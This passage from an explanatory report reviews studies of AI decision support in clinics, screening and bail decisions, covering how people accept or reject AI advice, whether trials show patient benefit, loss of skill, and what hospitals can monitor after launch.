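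Physicians also had good reason to take supportive citations seriously. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was CORA in 84% of cases with a supportive citation and 67% of cases without one. Even when physicians found no support for CORA's answer, it was twice as likely as their own to be right.

Most of the shortfall came from rejecting good advice, as in the knee study. The physicians turned down CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. A hospital that responded to this study by telling doctors to be more suspicious of citations could easily lower their accuracy. The study counted all errors equally, so it can't show whether the 17 errors would have done more harm than the 61.

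The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from physicians looking at each question twice. This effect seems to have been small, since in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt.

### When the chatbot asks questions

If users leave out important facts, a chatbot can ask for them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect the way people check the answer. In the study, 180 people judged an assistant's plans for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. The researchers had written the questions with GPT-5 and prepared all the plans in advance.

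Each participant saw one plan that met every stated requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, if a participant said she wanted to install the lock herself, a flawed plan might respect that preference but recommend a lock that would arrive in two weeks, even though the instructions required installation within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
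| Accepted a plan with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. Among these participants, 60% accepted a plan with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was on another topic. People may have regarded a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or a plan that followed their stated preference may have looked better to them. Zheng and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

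The questions raised acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of faulty plans by 13. If accepting a faulty plan is as bad as needlessly changing a correct one, the questions are worthwhile when more than 46% of plans are correct. If accepting a faulty plan is ten times as bad, they are worthwhile only when more than about 90% are correct.

This calculation leaves out the main purpose of asking questions, which is to get better answers. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of faulty plans in advance, so questions couldn't reduce it. In the public health trial, where more than half of the first messages were incomplete, questions about missing symptoms might have prevented many errors. The experiment on everyday decisions doesn't show whether such questions would also make patients check the advice less carefully. To find out, researchers could randomly assign patients to chatbots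 that do or don't ask about symptoms, and record both the quality of the advice and what patients do with it.

### Older models and current ones

The scores that models achieved on their own are the results least likely to apply to current chatbots. Goh and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, and Bean and colleagues between August and October 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether the people using them will benefit.

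The loss from incomplete messages may well shrink. Zheng and colleagues note that assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer. A model that is better at noticing missing symptoms would depend less on the user to volunteer them. A current model might also mention fewer irrelevant conditions, making the right one easier to pick out.

People's reluctance to accept good advice may be more persistent. GPT-5 is much newer than GPT-4, yet clinicians in the kidney trial still scored 20 points below GPT-5. If users keep rejecting the same share of right answers as models improve, they will fall further behind the AI.

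Citations may also improve the accuracy of a strong model less than that of a weaker one. Chanda and colleagues compared five models with and without CORA's search system on 2,207 exam questions. The search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by 8.6 percentage points but that of GPT-5 by only 0.3. On recently published cases that the models could not have seen in training, Gemma 3 gained 22.7 points and GPT-5 gained 3.4. The main reason to add citations to a strong model's answers would therefore be to help doctors check them, but the experiment with Llama-4 Scout did not settle whether citations do that.

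An organisation testing a current chatbot can save the conversations to find out which of these losses remain. For each case with a known answer, it should record whether the user gave the necessary facts, whether the chatbot's reply included the right answer, and whether the user adopted it. If the facts are missing, the chatbot should ask more questions. If the replies include the right answer but users don't adopt it, the organisation can try a shorter list or a clearer recommendation, then check that users don't also accept more wrong answers.

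## What happens when AI support goes into daily use

An AI tool can raise accuracy on test cases and still do little for the patients or defendants it was meant to help. In daily use, good advice helps them only if someone sees it and acts on it, and that action changes what happens to them.

Suppose a clinic installs a tool that could correct a mistake for one patient in ten, and that clinicians accept half of its corrections. In a study where clinicians read the advice for all 1,000 patients, they would make 50 fewer mistakes. In the clinic, they read it for only half of the patients, so they make 25 fewer. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, or don't take the medicine they are given, and the better decision changes the outcome for only one in five:

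1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 patients

Patients gain a tenth as much as in the study, even though the tool is just as accurate and clinicians are just as willing to accept its advice.

### Advice that nobody reads

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, first offered its clinicians a language model that they could consult by pressing a button in the patient's record. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024, with use rising from 4% at the start to 47% at the end. If clinicians used a tool in 21.7% of visits and it prevented a quarter of bad outcomes in those visits, it would prevent about 5% of bad outcomes overall.

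Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong about such a case never sees the correction. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend showing advice without waiting for a request. Clinicians' ratings would not have revealed the problem, because 99.5% were positive and those who never requested advice had nothing to rate.

Use can also fall after a good start. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of Shaked, a system built on several language models, in a hospital emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour of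 a shift. At that rate, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The specialist consultation cycle was 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could have been due to chance. Because the study compared only one unit with the system to one without it, differences in staffing could also have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

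Yesil blames tiredness for the decline. That could explain the fall within a shift, although doctors may also see fewer new patients late in a shift or have less time when the department is crowded. Tiredness doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, unless shifts were getting longer. Doctors may have lost interest in a new tool, or found that they seldom learned anything from it. The remedy depends on the cause, so a hospital should ask doctors why they stopped using it.

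The system's developers have reported much larger benefits. They said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). These figures may cover different patients and months, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the system.

Sometimes the advice doesn't reach the doctor. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of such projects, describes a Canadian emergency department where the AI could not exchange data with the hospital's other software, so staff had to print its output and hand it to doctors, which they did not always do.

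Some tools bring practical gains. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies, eight of which tested tools in live or prospective use. These reported faster treatment of heart attacks and, in one case, eight times as many detected cases of hepatitis C. The tools were sometimes less accurate than they had been on past records, and most of the studies came from single hospitals.

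### Better treatment plans without fewer treatment failures

Penda's next version checked each record automatically. It showed a green light if it found no problems, yellow if it found minor ones and red if it found critical ones. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with a nearly identical tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The next step was to find out whether patients did better.

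In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed urgent care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

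| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Better rating for recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment started after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

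In the first row, failures were slightly more common with AI, but the odds ratio is below 1, which favours AI. The two measures probably differ because officers with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but 90 of 675 at another. If failures are more common at the first clinic for other reasons, the simple percentages make the AI look worse than it is. The odds ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. Neither comparison shows a clear effect.

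#### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical tools halve the rate of bad outcomes. If the AI had prevented a quarter of failures, reducing the rate from 2% to 1.5%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 32,000 patients. Both estimates use the researchers' allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer.

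After adjustment, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The trial provides less evidence about rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including 6 deaths, to the tool. But when an event doesn't occur among *n* people, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the tool could still cause up to one serious event in about every 1,560 patients, or up to 250 a year at a network with almost 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

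#### Why better plans may not have helped

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases the claim in its title on better ratings, but the raters judged what officers had written, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. Some written plans may therefore have improved more than the care itself. Consistent with this, there was no clear change in prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although these comparisons involved few patients.

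Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. As in the knee study, rejecting good advice seems to have caused the larger loss.

Most patients had infections or fevers, and about 98% had no treatment failure, whether or not AI was used. A better plan can't improve the 14-day result of someone who would have recovered anyway. It might prevent a problem months later, but this trial couldn't show that. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more in places with lower standards.

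The tool may also be worth having because it could save money. The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it. That comparison leaves out the cost of the surrounding software, training and support, and the researchers decided after the trial to analyse spending.

### When the goal includes time or workload

A tool that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be useful if it saves work. A trial of such a tool has to show that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than an acceptable amount. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial can miss a serious loss of accuracy.

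The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with a European certificate that allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease, not live patients. According to the registration details on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except large language models, so the trial compared Prof. Valmed with the resources it would replace.

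| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figure for accuracy before help comes from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The doctors who used the software and the control group improved by about the same amount, so without the control group, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points.

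The software clearly saved time, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. If the answers are treated as independent, accuracy with the software could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 10 points better. The true uncertainty is larger because the trial used only three cases. Physicians using the software also became more confident than their results justified, with average confidence rising from 39% to 57%.

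The time saving may not extend to other users either. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), medical students with a language model were more accurate than students without one, but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

#### Breast screening with fewer readings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of this help from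 the effect of sorting the mammograms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) had as its main outcome the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Under a rule set in advance, the new procedure would pass if the trial could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed narrowly. The headline about a 12% cut overstates the result, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

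Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is a large benefit for a screening service short of radiologists, even if interval cancers stay the same. The share of healthy women with a normal screening result was 98.5% in both groups, so the lower workload didn't come with more false alarms.

Screening also detected 29% more cancers with AI, and its sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With AI, radiologists therefore found some 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening.

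Whether this helps women depends on the remaining 65 or so cancers. Finding them early may save lives if they would have grown and appeared later, but any women whose cancers would never have caused symptoms got treatment they didn't need. The number of cancers found in later screening rounds would help settle this, since it should fall if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward. When the results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Other countries and other software therefore still need their own tests.

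### Judges and outcomes that nobody can see

Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. Nobody can observe how a defendant held in jail would have behaved if released, so a study that scored only the people released would count wrongful releases but miss every needless demand for bail.

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of this decision in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula scored each defendant's risk and recommended a decision, and the judge saw its output in a randomly chosen part of the cases. Invented numbers show how randomisation helps with the missing outcomes:

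| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released, later misconduct | 140 | 150 |
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 570 |
| Cash bail, conduct if released unknown | 300 | 280 |

Let *U* be the number of people in each group who would behave well if released. We can't observe *U*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided who was in which. The judge needlessly demands bail from *U* − 560 people without the score and from *U* − 570 with it, which is 10 fewer whatever *U* is. The judge also wrongly releases 10 more people. The total number of errors is therefore unchanged:

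(150 − 140) + [(*U* − 570) − (*U* − 560)] = 10 − 10 = 0

If a wrongful release counts as twice as bad as needless bail, showing the judge the score makes the decisions worse. This method doesn't require guessing how the 300 people would have behaved, but it assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, because the formula would release some people from whom the judge demanded bail. Suppose, in the group with hidden scores, there are 120 such people. In another 220 cases, the formula recommends bail but the judge releases the defendant, and 70 of these defendants commit misconduct while 150 don't. If *x* of the 120 would commit misconduct after release, then

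formula's errors − judge's errors = (150 − 70) + *x* − (120 − *x*) = 2*x* − 40

The formula makes anywhere from 40 fewer errors than the judge, if none of the 120 would commit misconduct, to 200 more, if all of them would.

Data from the other group can narrow these bounds. Suppose the formula recommends release for 600 people in each group. With the score hidden, the judge releases 480 of them and 70 commit misconduct, so between 70 and 190 would commit misconduct if all 600 were released. With the score shown, the judge releases 530 and 80 commit misconduct, which narrows the range to between 80 and 150. Since the groups are alike, this range applies to both, and *x* must be between 10 and 80. The formula then makes between 20 fewer and 120 more errors than the judge. Real data also have sampling error, which widens the range.

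Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the formula's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The formula alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. A court that replaced the judge with the formula because algorithms usually do better than people in other experiments would probably have made its decisions worse.

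The result covers one county and one formula. Because the trial randomised by case, the judge's experience with the scores may have influenced decisions in the cases where they were hidden. The recorded outcome is also a substitute for the real goal, because a new arrest is not the same as a new crime. Where police patrol some districts more heavily, people who live there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour.

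### Whether people lose skill

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the skilling effect described earlier, in which using an AI changes how well people work without it. They studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI for spotting polyps. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the AI. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

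| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the result.

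But the comparison between periods was not randomised, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the additional patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture. Detection with AI in the second period was also lower than detection without it in the first. If loss of skill were the only change, we would expect the AI to make up for at least some of it, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection with or without AI.

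Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. A doctor who gets used to being prompted might instead scan the screen less actively on days without the AI, a change of habit that might be easier to reverse. A stepped double wedge trial would help separate these explanations, because it compares doctors who have just stopped using the AI with doctors who never used it. If those who stopped did worse at first but recovered within a few weeks, they would have lost a habit rather than a skill.

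### What to monitor after launch

Results from before launch apply to the software version, users and cases studied at that time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their findings apply to one version of a language model. Hospitals therefore need to keep measuring doctors' accuracy, ideally including a small, randomly chosen group who continue to work without the tool. If accuracy falls in both groups, the cases have probably become harder, but if it falls only among doctors with the tool, the tool is the likely cause.

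Small audits produce false alarms. Suppose radiologists read 72% of knee scans correctly without advice and 78% with it, and the hospital checks 200 randomly chosen scans each month. If nothing has changed, their measured accuracy with advice will still fall below 72% by chance in about one month in 50. About one hospital in five would see this at least once a year. If their true accuracy with advice has dropped to 70%, a single audit has about a 70% chance of showing a result below 72%. One result below 72% is a reason to check a larger sample, and two in a row are a reason to switch the advice off until someone finds the cause.

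Serious harm needs a faster response. In the Kenyan trial, researchers reported serious adverse events to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board held its first review after 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A hospital can let a similar committee recommend suspending a tool in ordinary use before the number of injuries is statistically significant.

A clinic network should also decide before launch the smallest benefit that would justify using the tool. If it requires at least 15 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the Kenyan result rules out the tool, because the most favourable figure in the interval is 13 fewer. If it requires only five fewer, the result is inconclusive and the network needs more data.

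| What to record | How | When to investigate | When to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Log when advice appears and when someone opens it, by week and hour of shift | Use falls by a third from its first-month level | Use stays too low to justify the cost after a redesign |
| Accuracy of the AI | Check a random sample of cases each month, and before every software update | Accuracy falls in any important group of cases | People follow the AI in cases where they would do better alone, and the hospital can't hide that advice |
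| Reliance | Collect first answers on a small random sample | People accept more wrong advice or reject more right advice | Decisions with advice are worse than decisions in the group without it |
| Final outcome | Follow up patients in both groups, including those who don't return | The outcome gets worse with the tool | The whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile benefit |
| Serious harm | Report and review each event within days | Any event that the advice may have caused | Suspend after one serious event that could recur; withdraw if nobody can fix the cause |
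| Time and workload | Measure the whole task, including later tests and repeat visits | Time saved in one place reappears elsewhere | Saving work was the purpose, and total work hasn't fallen |
| Skill without AI | Test people regularly on cases without advice, alongside colleagues who don't use it | Unaided accuracy falls only among users | Users fall below the minimum for safe work during an outage, and practice doesn't restore their skill |
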